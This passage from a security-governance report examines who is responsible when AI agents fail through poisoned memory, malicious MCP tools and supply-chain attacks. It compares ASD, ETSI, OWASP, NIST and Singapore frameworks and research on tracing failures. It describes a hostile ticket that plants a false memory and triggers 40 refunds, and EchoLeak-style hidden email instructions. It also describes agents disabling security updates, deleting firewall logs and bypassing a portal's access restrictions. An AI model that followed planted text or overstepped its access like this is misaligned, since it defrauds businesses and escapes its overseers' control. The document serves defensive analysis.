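The percentages are far apart because they count different things. A server without OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access without sharing a password, may still require a key. A better measure of open access is that 106 of 464 servers in one of Padilla's July scans let anyone use their tools without a credential. Ma and colleagues measured the access that publishers request, and some deployers will have granted less. Their comparison also leaves out queries that users configure at runtime, which might justify broader access. Even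 so, the publishers of 47 of the 254 servers requested complete control of the database, though the code of 31 of those servers only read and added records.

The evidence on tool poisoning conflicts. Kraishan found no case in 14,353 servers, while Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414. Kraishan's search could detect only openly worded instructions, and Padilla sampled a wider range of sources than the official registry. Padilla's count also includes automated findings that manual review may not have confirmed, since the study reported only 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds. Both studies provide much stronger evidence of missing access checks than of poisoned descriptions.

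### Why nobody owns the connection

At the retailer, the connector's publisher secures its code, and the platform vendor secures the environment the agent runs in. A support manager signs in to the ticketing system and grants the agent access. The payments company checks that requests come from the retailer's account. None of these parties is responsible for checking whether a stranger's ticket could lead to a payment.

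The support manager created the connection and can withdraw it, but may not know enough to be responsible for its security. A sign-in page typically lists the access a connector requests, but not the tool descriptions, the agent's other tools or what the agent will do with the results. The manager may also change jobs while the connection continues to work. A security team might review the connector before the retailer buys it, but would also need to know about every later change to the connector and every tool that colleagues add.

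Technical safeguards also work with partial information. In the database systems that Ma and colleagues analysed, the MCP software handles the tool call but may never receive the resulting database command. The database receives the command and the account name, but if several servers share an account, it cannot identify which server sent the command. The operating system can identify the program that sent the command, but its access controls do not normally distinguish a command that reads a table from one that deletes it.

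Ma and colleagues built a safeguard, MAP, that identifies the program and inspects the command before it leaves the machine. Each server has a limit of reading, writing or administering, and MAP blocks any command that exceeds it. MAP enforced every combination of limit and command that they tested, and it reduced the median number of queries handled per second by 13.6%. The design assumes that a trustworthy "deployment authority" knows what each server is for and sets the limits, but nobody has that role in the refund case. MAP also leaves finer decisions, such as which tables a server may read, to the database's own controls.

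Retailers often can't pass the job to the publisher either, because they can't reach the publisher to negotiate security duties. Padilla reports that most MCP servers come from individual developers, many of whom list no contact address for security reports, and that some have abandoned code that is still running. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 had disappeared three days later.

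A connection also fits poorly into the lists that organisations use to assign owners. The connector may appear in a list of software, its publisher in a list of suppliers and its credential in a list of accounts, each with a different owner. The permission to combine the connector's results with a payments tool may not appear in any of them. This is a governance gap because several people have some means to act, but nobody has a written duty covering the whole path.

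### What differs from an ordinary software supply chain

Many of these risks are familiar from ordinary software. Programmers often install packages from strangers, and attackers have long exploited this by publishing look-alikes and taking over maintainers' accounts. The March attack on LiteLLM was of this kind. One of the two malicious versions ran its code at installation, before any model had read anything. An MCP server could have brought it in as a dependency, but so could many other programs.

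Ordinary precautions would also have worked. A lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of each package, would have kept an existing installation on the earlier version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. It recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided both the March release and the October release, which LiteLLM contained on the day it appeared. Waiting helps only if somebody discovers the problem before the period ends, and it can delay urgent fixes.

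Some of MCP's weaknesses exist because it is new. Older package registries responded to attacks by preventing changes to published versions and adding proof of where a package came from and warnings about withdrawn releases. Kraishan recommends similar measures for MCP, including a record of each change to a tool's definition and renewed consent when a server moves to another host. Registry operators could adopt these measures without changing how agents work.

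Unlike conventional software, an AI agent selects tools while it is running. A programmer normally decides in advance which functions a program calls and in what order, so testers can examine those paths before release. An agent may use a sequence of tools for the first time while serving a real customer. Reviewing the list of installed tools, as a company would review a list of packages, doesn't show what the agent will do with them.

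An agent also reads a tool's description and may follow instructions in it. A conventional program does not read the manual of a library it uses, so a misleading manual can affect the program only by misleading a programmer. A scanner that looks for dangerous code could miss a harmful description because the description is in ordinary English.

The same applies to results from remote services. Companies have always depended on online services whose operators can change them without notice, but an agent, unlike conventional software, might follow a sentence that appears in the data it receives. A company can keep a tool's code and description at versions it has reviewed, but not its results, because it uses the tool to get new information. The retailer could have approved one version of the ticket connector, blocked every update, and still received the hostile ticket.

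## The view that existing security frameworks are enough

Some specialists argue that agents need no security framework of their own, because a company's existing rules, staff and audits can cover memory and tools too. For decades, security staff have restricted what programs can do. A company can likewise restrict what an agent can do after reading a support ticket, even though it cannot control what customers write in one.

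The most authoritative version of this view comes from May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies advise organisations to handle AI security through the cyber security frameworks they already have, rather than as "a separate or standalone discipline".

### The case for existing frameworks

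The agencies' main reason is that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". An agent runs on ordinary computers and signs in to services over ordinary networks, so many attacks on those also work on an agent. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Several failures described earlier fit this account. MemClaw omitted a permission check, attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token, and more than a fifth of the MCP servers in one scan let anyone use their tools without a credential. Companies had standard remedies for all these problems before anyone built an agent.

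Old principles can also stop attacks that nobody detects. One is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The retailer could split its agent into one part that reads tickets and another that makes only the payments approved in the order system. Hostile text might still arrive in a ticket, a tool description or a stored memory, but the part that reads it could not issue a refund. The agencies recommend this kind of separation, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The control works even if nobody recognises the false note, which is a considerable advantage because checks on new memory entries often miss malicious ones that lie dormant.

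One of the agencies' examples closely resembles the refund case. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then misuse account functions and reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. Any experienced security team would know the remedies, which are to review components before installing them, check permissions at each request, and keep systems apart so a break-in cannot spread.

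A separate regime for AI could create new gaps in responsibility between teams. The malicious LiteLLM release was an ordinary software package that reached an engineer's laptop through an MCP server. A company with one team for AI security and another for software security would first have to decide which team should respond, and each could reasonably expect the other to act. The agencies argue that the distinction between AI and other security risks "increasingly disappears" as organisations embed AI in their work.

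An established security programme also has a budget, an incident plan and someone responsible for both. If it already requires every data store to have an owner, that rule could cover agent memory immediately. A new AI programme would have to negotiate for all of this while the company was already using agents.

### Five kinds of risk and three audiences

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires, or when an attacker takes over its identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor choices in setting up the system, such as adding a component without reviewing it.

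Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its developers did not intend. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Or a malicious insider might ask an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

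Structural risks arise because agents, tools and data are connected, so a fault in one can spread to others. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to tell afterwards why an agent acted. When several agents contribute to a payment decision, investigators may not be able to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

Existing frameworks suit some of these categories better than others. Companies have long experience with excessive privileges and careless configuration. An agent that accepts a casual sentence as an instruction, as in the firewall example, is a newer problem, but the agencies recommend a conventional remedy, which is to deny agents write access to logs. Structural and accountability risks are harder to address with existing frameworks. The agencies call the traditional analysis of one component at a time "insufficient" and recommend methods from safety engineering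 that examine how components interact. They also acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

The agencies give advice for four stages of an agent's life and say who should read each part. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. The agencies do not define these groups. In the refund case, the retailer is both developer and operator, because its team built the agent and its business runs it. The platform company is a vendor, and the publisher of the ticket connector has no category of its own.

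The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's "memory interactions", but they address this advice to vendors and operators together. If only the platform vendor can see those interactions, the retailer cannot follow the advice, and the vendor could reasonably assume that monitoring is the retailer's job.

The agencies also attach a condition to their endorsement of existing frameworks, saying that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that reads customers' records and pays out money arguably does not meet that condition. The guidance therefore gives little support to the claim that existing frameworks are enough for agents that do sensitive work.

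### Memory, tools and owners in the documents

One way to test this view is to check whether each framework document mentions agent memory, mentions agent tools, gives controls for them, and names an owner.

ETSI, a European standards body, treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard for AI systems in general. OWASP, a community project known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, one of the list's leaders, summarises it in *Agentic Security* (2026). The table gives the heading, clause or entry behind each answer.

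| Document | Mentions agent memory | Mentions agent tools | Controls | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Yes, as a component that attackers can exploit ("Increased attack surface", "Controlled context") | Yes ("Tool use") | Memory: monitoring ("Monitoring and auditing"). Tools: a detailed list ("Manage third-party components") | Not named. Organisations should define risk ownership in their policies ("Governance") |
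| EN 304 223, ETSI | No | No | General duties that could cover both, including external components (5.1.2-4), permissions (5.1.2-6) and restoring a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | Partly. 12 of the 13 principles list the groups they primarily apply to (clause 4 and the start of each principle) |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as summarised by Sotiropoulos | Yes (ASI06, memory and context poisoning) | Yes (ASI02, tool misuse; ASI04, supply chain) | Memory: isolation, encryption and validation before storage. Tools: narrow permissions, approval of actions and fixed versions | Not named in the list of key mitigations |

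The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, are older and more general. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff dates them to January and December 2023 and lists them as risk and governance frameworks, separately from work on agents. A company can use either to organise how it manages AI risks, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that many organisations already treat NIST's framework as their main guide. But NIST is developing its security controls for agents in separate documents, so a company that adopts the framework still needs to get those controls elsewhere.

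#### Memory

The six agencies recognise that agents put stored memories into the model's input and that attackers can exploit this, but the only control they recommend specifically for memory is monitoring. They give no advice on what an agent may save, how long it should keep an entry, how to separate one user's memories from another's, or how to remove a false entry.

Some of the agencies' general advice would help, such as validating and sanitising all inputs and being able to return a system to known-good behaviour. An engineer who knew about memory poisoning could apply both to the memory store, but one who didn't might check customers' messages and overlook the notes that the agent writes for itself. The agencies also say that agents should consider how trustworthy each source of data is, which is possible only if the memory store has kept each entry's source.

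ETSI's standard fits memory less well because it defines data poisoning as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. The hostile ticket changed no training data, so the incident at the retailer falls outside the definition. ETSI also requires checks on data when developers design a model and when they revise it after user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1), but an agent's memory can change every hour while the model stays the same.

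Sotiropoulos explains that developers increasingly use memory to adapt an agent instead of retraining its model, so risks that once arose in a controlled training process now arise in systems already in use. A framework that mainly checks training will miss many of them. ETSI's rule on deletion has a similar limitation, because it applies when a company retires a model or system (5.5.1-2), not when someone needs to remove one false entry from the memory of an agent still in use.

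OWASP's list fills much of this gap. It has a separate entry for memory, and Sotiropoulos's summary warns against storing outside data in memory without validating it. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-leader of that entry says the core issue is an agent that receives untrusted input and "carries it forward". One of Sotiropoulos's examples shows why human approval may not be enough. A poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a supplier's payment has passed the company's checks, and a finance employee who trusts the report approves a fraudulent payment.

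Defenders of existing frameworks can reply that OWASP's list is one of those frameworks, and the six agencies do recommend OWASP's work for analysing threats. This makes their view easier to defend but also changes it, because general security rules were not enough until specialists added guidance written for agents. A company that relied only on its older database and access policies would still lack controls on what an agent may remember.

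#### Tools

The documents are much stronger on tools. The six agencies recommend taking components only from trusted sources, keeping a register of them, and obtaining a software bill of materials (a list of the parts inside a product). They tell organisations to permit only approved tools in approved versions and to verify these regularly. They also recommend logging each tool use in readable form, restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

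Approving tools version by version would have helped in the postmark-mcp and LiteLLM incidents if the rule also covered packages that an MCP server installs for itself. However, the agencies say that components should be up to date before an organisation includes them. Read strictly, this conflicts with PyPI's advice to wait a few days before installing a new release, so someone has to choose between the risk of an old flaw and the risk of a hostile update.

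ETSI does not mention agent tools, but several of its general requirements apply to them. It requires developers and system operators to carry out a security assessment of any external component (5.1.2-4) and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems (5.1.2-6). It also requires an inventory of assets that includes their connections and dependencies (5.2.1-1). Such an inventory could record that the ticket connector and the payments tool serve the same agent, which the retailer's separate lists of software, suppliers and accounts might not show. Analysing threats again whenever a setting changes (5.1.3-1.1) would give the retailer a chance to consider what the two tools can do together.

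Least privilege is less effective when an agent needs a dangerous combination of tools to do its job. An email assistant, for example, is useless if it can neither read nor send email. Sotiropoulos describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to send private data to an outsider. Copilot used the victim's own permissions, so it would have passed a check on whether the user could read the data. Sotiropoulos concludes that zero trust, which means checking every request instead of trusting anything inside a network, "still matters but alone is not enough", and adds controls on content, monitoring and separation of duties.

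#### Owners

None of the three documents names an individual or job title as the owner of an agent's memory or tools. The six agencies come closest, with two short recommendations that organisations define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors and harm that the system causes. Both appear in the parts of the guidance for vendors and operators. The agencies are more specific about who should decide when an action needs human approval, which they say is a job for system designers or operators and never the agent.

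ETSI goes further and assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt AI systems; system operators, who deploy or maintain them; and data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of the data a system needs to function. Agent memory fits that description of data, so the data custodian is plausibly responsible for its security.

Under this definition, the retailer and the platform vendor are both data custodians in the refund case. The retailer decides which users' entries to keep apart, and the vendor runs the memory manager that extracts and merges entries. ETSI accepts that a system can have several data custodians but does not say which should remove a false entry. The duties of developers and system operators also overlap. The retailer holds both roles, so it must limit the agent's permissions either way. The vendor may also be a system operator, because ETSI includes businesses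 that deploy AI for others under contract.

ETSI does give the retailer some grounds for making demands of the vendor. System operators should obtain assurance that an outside company can deal with any security risk it is responsible for (5.1.3-3). Contracts with cloud companies should support ETSI's infrastructure requirements (5.2.2-6), which include a tested recovery plan. Both are recommendations, and neither helps a small customer whose vendor refuses to negotiate.

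### Where NIST's work on agents stands

NIST is adapting its existing methods to agents, and much of that work remains unfinished. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised research, guidelines and other results in the following months. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the guidelines as voluntary. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require from suppliers.

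According to Schlenoff's timeline, no consensus standards for agents existed yet in February 2026. NIST has continued to publish on the subject since then. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a NIST playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The control overlays could do the most to answer the four questions. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts a set of them to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for several overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as "proposed use cases" after an update on October 20, 2026, and its only overlay text was a January outline for predictive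 AI. The update mainly changed the project's name, because a presidential order in September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

A third project concerns how agents identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked which existing identity standards suit agents and how organisations might need to adapt them. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes a "planned" demonstration project. NIST's own project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still refers to a "potential" project whose scope depends on feedback.

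NIST has used the responses in a series of blog posts. One explains that shared credentials undermine accountability because a service can no longer verify who is making a request. The database servers described earlier, which share an account, have this problem. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Better identity records would help an owner identify which agent acted and for whom. They would not have prevented the 40 refunds, since the retailer's agent used its own valid account and was wrong only about what the customer was entitled to.

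NIST's approach partly supports both sides. It bases its overlays on an existing catalogue and its identity project on existing standards, which suggests that it considers them sound. But NIST would have little reason to write separate overlays for agents if the catalogue already contained all the guidance organisations needed.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that specialists see a need for more than existing security frameworks. Gekker and colleagues consulted over 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority in AI security and a risk management framework for agents as the tenth. They ranked the risk framework fourth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues warn that traditional security measures and governance frameworks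 "may no longer suffice" for agents.

Their ranking deserves some caution because the sample was small. One author also co-founded a company that builds oversight tools for agents and could profit from both recommendations. Other authors work for a firm that sells AI security assessments. The authors disclosed these interests, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking concerns priorities for improvement, so it does not show that a company that carefully applies today's frameworks will fail.

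### Whether standards should leave the owner unnamed

Defenders of general standards can argue that the standards are right not to name owners, because firms divide decisions differently. In a firm of ten people, the founder may approve the agent, choose its tools and pay for any mistakes. In a bank, these decisions might be split among a business manager, a technology risk committee and a procurement department. If a standard made the head of information security the owner everywhere, the small firm would have nobody in that role, and the bank's head of information security might lack the authority over the product needed to carry out the duty.

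The amount of risk worth accepting also differs between organisations. ETSI tells system operators to choose controls based on what the controls cost and how much risk the organisation tolerates (5.1.3-1.3). A retailer might accept occasional false refunds of $20 to serve customers faster, while a hospital could not accept a similar error rate in prescriptions. A standards committee cannot make that choice for them. The six agencies do not explain why they name no owner, but these differences would be a good reason.

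This argument is a good reason not to name a job title in a standard, but a standard could still describe the powers an owner needs. For each agent, it could require the organisation to name one person who can limit what the agent stores, have a false entry removed, and suspend its tools. The founder could fill that role in the small firm, and a business manager could in the bank. The six agencies' recommendation is weaker because a company could satisfy it by naming somebody who has none of these powers.

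Differences between organisations are also a poor reason to leave the division of responsibility between companies undefined. A platform vendor may offer the same memory service to thousands of customers, and whether a customer can inspect or delete an entry depends on how the vendor built the service, not on the customer's management structure. ETSI's general standard already assigns duties by role, and Singapore's framework separates the company that supplies the platform from the one that builds the agent. A standard could use the same distinction to require vendors to record the source of each memory entry and give customers a working way to delete the entry.

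## The view that the organisation using the agent should answer

Even if a standard gave vendors clear duties, somebody would still have to answer to the people an agent harmed. A common view is that the deployer should, which in the refund case is the retailer. The retailer might have claims against the platform vendor or the publisher of the ticket connector, but on this view it could not send a harmed customer to them instead.

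### The argument from choice and benefit

The argument starts from the deployer's choice of task. The retailer decided to let software handle refunds. It could have used the same platform to run an agent that only told customers when their parcels would arrive, and a false note about refunds would then have cost nothing. The vendor did not choose the task and may not have known about it.

The deployer also grants the agent its access. The agent could pay refunds because the retailer connected a payments tool and supplied the credentials. Many publishers of MCP servers request too much access, but a deployer can often grant less.

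Another premise is that whoever benefits from the agent should pay for the harm it causes. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year, according to a case study that IMDA published. Suppose a company's agent saves it $100,000 a year but causes $150,000 of harm to other people. If those people bear the losses, the company profits from an agent that does more harm than good. Making the company pay for the harm removes its incentive to keep using such an agent.

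Finally, an injured person can usually find the deployer. A customer whose details leak through the retailer's agent has a receipt from the retailer, but has probably never heard of the company that published the connector.

This last premise is weaker when an agent harms someone who never dealt with the deployer. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, describes an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines. On June 18 it bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files, but nobody notified Services Australia until September 10. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until four days later.

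Whether an outsider can identify an agent also depends partly on its supplier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A deployer that bought one of those six might be hard to find through no choice of its own.

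The four premises support different kinds of responsibility. The deployer controls the agent's task and access, and so has power over how much harm an error can do. That is a good reason to make it accountable and let it decide which risks to accept. The deployer also benefits from the agent, which is a reason to make it pay for losses, though the vendor benefits too, through its fees. Being easy to find makes the deployer a sensible first contact, but does little to settle who should run each safeguard. None of the premises shows that the deployer could have prevented a particular failure.

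### What Singapore asks of deployers

The fullest statement of this view is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The country's digital ministry announced the first version in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), which stressed that "humans are ultimately accountable". The framework guides organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. In version 1.5, from May 2026, IMDA writes that these organisations and the people who oversee the agents "remain accountable" for what the agents do.

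IMDA bases its advice mainly on the deployer's control over how it uses the agent, and does not argue from benefit. Before deployment, it says, an organisation should consider how much harm an error could do, whether it is reversible, and how sensitive the data is. IMDA says the risk rises if an agent can keep sensitive data from one session to the next, or if the organisation has limited visibility into a supplier's agent.

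Dayos, for example, scored each type of IT ticket by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. But Dayos built the platform its agent runs on, so it had more control than most customers would.

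IMDA then divides duties among four groups inside the organisation. It offers this as an illustration, because organisations differ.

| Group | Main duties | Closest link to memory or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, the approach to risk and routes for escalating problems | Limits on the data agents may reach |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Design requirements and monitoring |
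| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline safeguards and secure templates, and look for weaknesses | Threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might get in |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training and report problems | Reporting faults |

IMDA does not explicitly assign responsibility for memory to any of these groups. The cybersecurity team comes closest, because IMDA's advice on threat modelling lists memory poisoning as a common threat. But a team that identifies a threat may have no authority over the design. At the retailer, the cybersecurity team could warn that tickets might lead the agent to store false notes, and the product team could monitor the agent's replies, without either team having a duty to check what the agent had stored.

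The technical advice has a similar gap. Section 2.3.1, on controls during design and development, contains a table of sample controls for planning, tools, protocols and interactions between agents. For tools, it recommends strict input formats and the fewest permissions that will do the job. For MCP, it recommends a list of trusted servers and isolation for any code they run. Memory has no row of its own and appears only in the advice to "limit shared memory access between agents". That would not have helped the retailer, because the same agent wrote and read the false note.

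A case study in the same section describes a stronger safeguard. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs a public-facing agent whose memory comes from a dataset that the company's internal agents select. Employees also vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. The retailer could adopt part of this by keeping ticket text out of long-term memory, but having employees read every ticket first would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

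For a fuller list of controls, IMDA refers readers to a draft from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and a framework from GovTech, the government's technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the GovTech framework, which treats memory and tools as separate components and links each risk in its register to technical controls. Khoo, Foo and Lee expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation applies several controls. A deployer that uses the framework will have a better method for analysing memory, but must still decide which team should apply it.

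IMDA's general advice could have prevented much of the loss without any memory controls. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the retailer had required approval for refunds, an employee would have seen each of the 40 before the agent paid it. The employee might still have approved them, particularly if the request described the customer as "pre-approved". IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well before. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how long they take, which would help the retailer notice someone who approved 40 refunds in two minutes.

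### Contracts with suppliers, and what to do when a supplier is opaque

IMDA does not expect deployers to do all the work themselves. Where a deployer relies on a model developer, an agent supplier or the host of an outside tool or MCP server, IMDA advises the deployer to set out each party's obligations in the contract, including those on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the terms leave gaps, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance.

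A useful contract between the retailer and the connector's publisher might require the publisher to give notice before changing the connector and to provide a contact for security reports. A contract with the platform vendor might require the vendor to record the source of every memory entry. IMDA does not specify terms like these, and for many MCP servers there may be nobody to negotiate them with.

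IMDA also acknowledges that outside suppliers' agents can be hard to observe. A customer may not know what information an agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how it stores data. IMDA advises customers to ask for disclosures and for technical features such as access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and past access. If the supplier lacks these features, the customer should consider another supplier, build its own system, or limit how it uses the agent, for example by withholding sensitive data.

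When GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025, it at first limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and allowed no connections to MCP servers. Its developers could use the agents within these limits while it built central logging and a process for approving servers. In the second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5, GovTech planned to allow approved servers one at a time, starting with the design service Figma.

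The retailer could likewise let its agent read tickets and draft refunds but have employees make the payments. This would save less time, but a false memory could no longer trigger a payment directly.

### What deployers can see and change

The main objection is that a deployer cannot answer for something it can neither see nor change. For example, only the operator of the MemClaw memory service could repair the fault in it. Making a customer responsible for that fault would not help anyone find it sooner, and the customer would have no means to fix it.

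Part of the reply is that an organisation can be answerable for a result it did not cause. A restaurant owes an explanation to a customer who falls ill, even if a supplier contaminated the food, and can then take the matter up with the supplier. But this works well only if the restaurant can find out what happened, and a deployer often has limited evidence about its agent.

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. The proportion missing was highest, at 66%, for enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate their work. For 25 agents, the developers published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that many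 developers concentrate on the underlying model, although critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

These figures measure public disclosure, and the researchers did not test the products. A large customer might receive test results under a confidentiality agreement, and some vendors will have published more since the end of 2025. The figures are most relevant to small customers, who may have no other information.

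Customers' access to records of their own agents also varied. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and six gave summaries of their reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. IMDA notes that the reasoning a model writes down may not faithfully explain what it did, so even a detailed trace needs careful reading.

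#### Stored memories and their origins

The Index's findings do not show how many products let customers inspect stored memories. Developers can read everything that Anthropic's memory tool stores, and Copilot users can view their saved memories, but customers on a managed platform can see only what the vendor chose to display.

Knowing where a memory entry came from is also more useful than reading it, because a reader can't tell from the words "pre-approved for refunds" who supplied them. Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, argues that companies should record where each important input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it entered memory. Without this record, investigators may be able to establish what an agent did but not what influenced it. Goli also recommends naming an owner for each kind of evidence. Security operations, for example, would keep the record of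 the agent's steps, though on many platforms they could do so only if the vendor's software produced it.

#### Actions outside the agent's logs

An agent's log normally contains the request it sent to a tool and the result it received. The tool's actions in between may appear only in the tool provider's records, if at all. For example, while the malicious version of postmark-mcp was leaking data, a customer's log could have shown an ordinary successful call.

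A deployer can find some leaks by testing an agent from outside, without access to the vendor's code. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal data to the wrong employees. The consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights to ask the agent increasingly indirect questions about four areas of the business. It then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. This kind of test costs money and cannot show that there are no other leaks.

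### Whether anyone can trace a failure

If a deployer could reliably trace each failure to its cause, it could compensate the customer and recover the money from the supplier at fault. Researchers have tested methods for a simpler version of this task. Each method tries to identify, from the log of a failed run, which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred.

The best-known dataset, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, labelled with the responsible agent and step. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. The source of each failure is therefore known, but the inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

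Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much finding the cause of an agent failure depends on what the log contains. They collected 220 naturally failed runs, including everything each agent received as well as what it produced. With the full record, their standard method found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the information about how the system was set up, accuracy fell to about 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. They also judged that in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

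Methods have improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On the original Who&When runs, this raised accuracy in identifying the exact step to 52.7%, compared with 17.9% for the same model when it was simply given the whole log and asked. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received, so that blame falls on an agent that misreads a correct result and not on one that merely passes the mistake on.

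| Study | Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Natural | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | Natural | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 from Who&When Pro | Inserted | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,228 from both datasets | Mixed | 66.8 | 57.6 |

The studies used different runs and models, so the table is not a ranking. Deng and colleagues measured agent accuracy on only 89 of the 300 Who&When Pro runs. Guo and colleagues averaged their scores over five groups of runs, and accuracy on the exact step ranged from 31.0% in a group of natural failures to 80.9% in a group of inserted ones. They also found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, comparing two parts of the log revealed which step the dataset's creators had altered. They removed this clue before testing,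 but it is still a reason to be cautious about high scores on inserted errors.

Even a single agent, like the retailer's, can be hard to investigate. On the natural failures of a single coding agent, Chen and colleagues' method found the exact step at fault only 29.6% of the time. Results are better on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, where the errors were inserted. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves those runs out of its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", meaning that methods already get almost all of them right.

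Sometimes there may be no single correct answer about which step was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure. The answer also depends on how the decisive error is defined. Guo and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake.

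In the refund case, the earliest-error rule would point to the moment the agent stored the false note. But if the retailer had made an employee responsible for checking refunds, and that employee had approved all 40, Chen and colleagues' rule would point to the employee. A log can show who failed to check only if someone has already assigned that duty.

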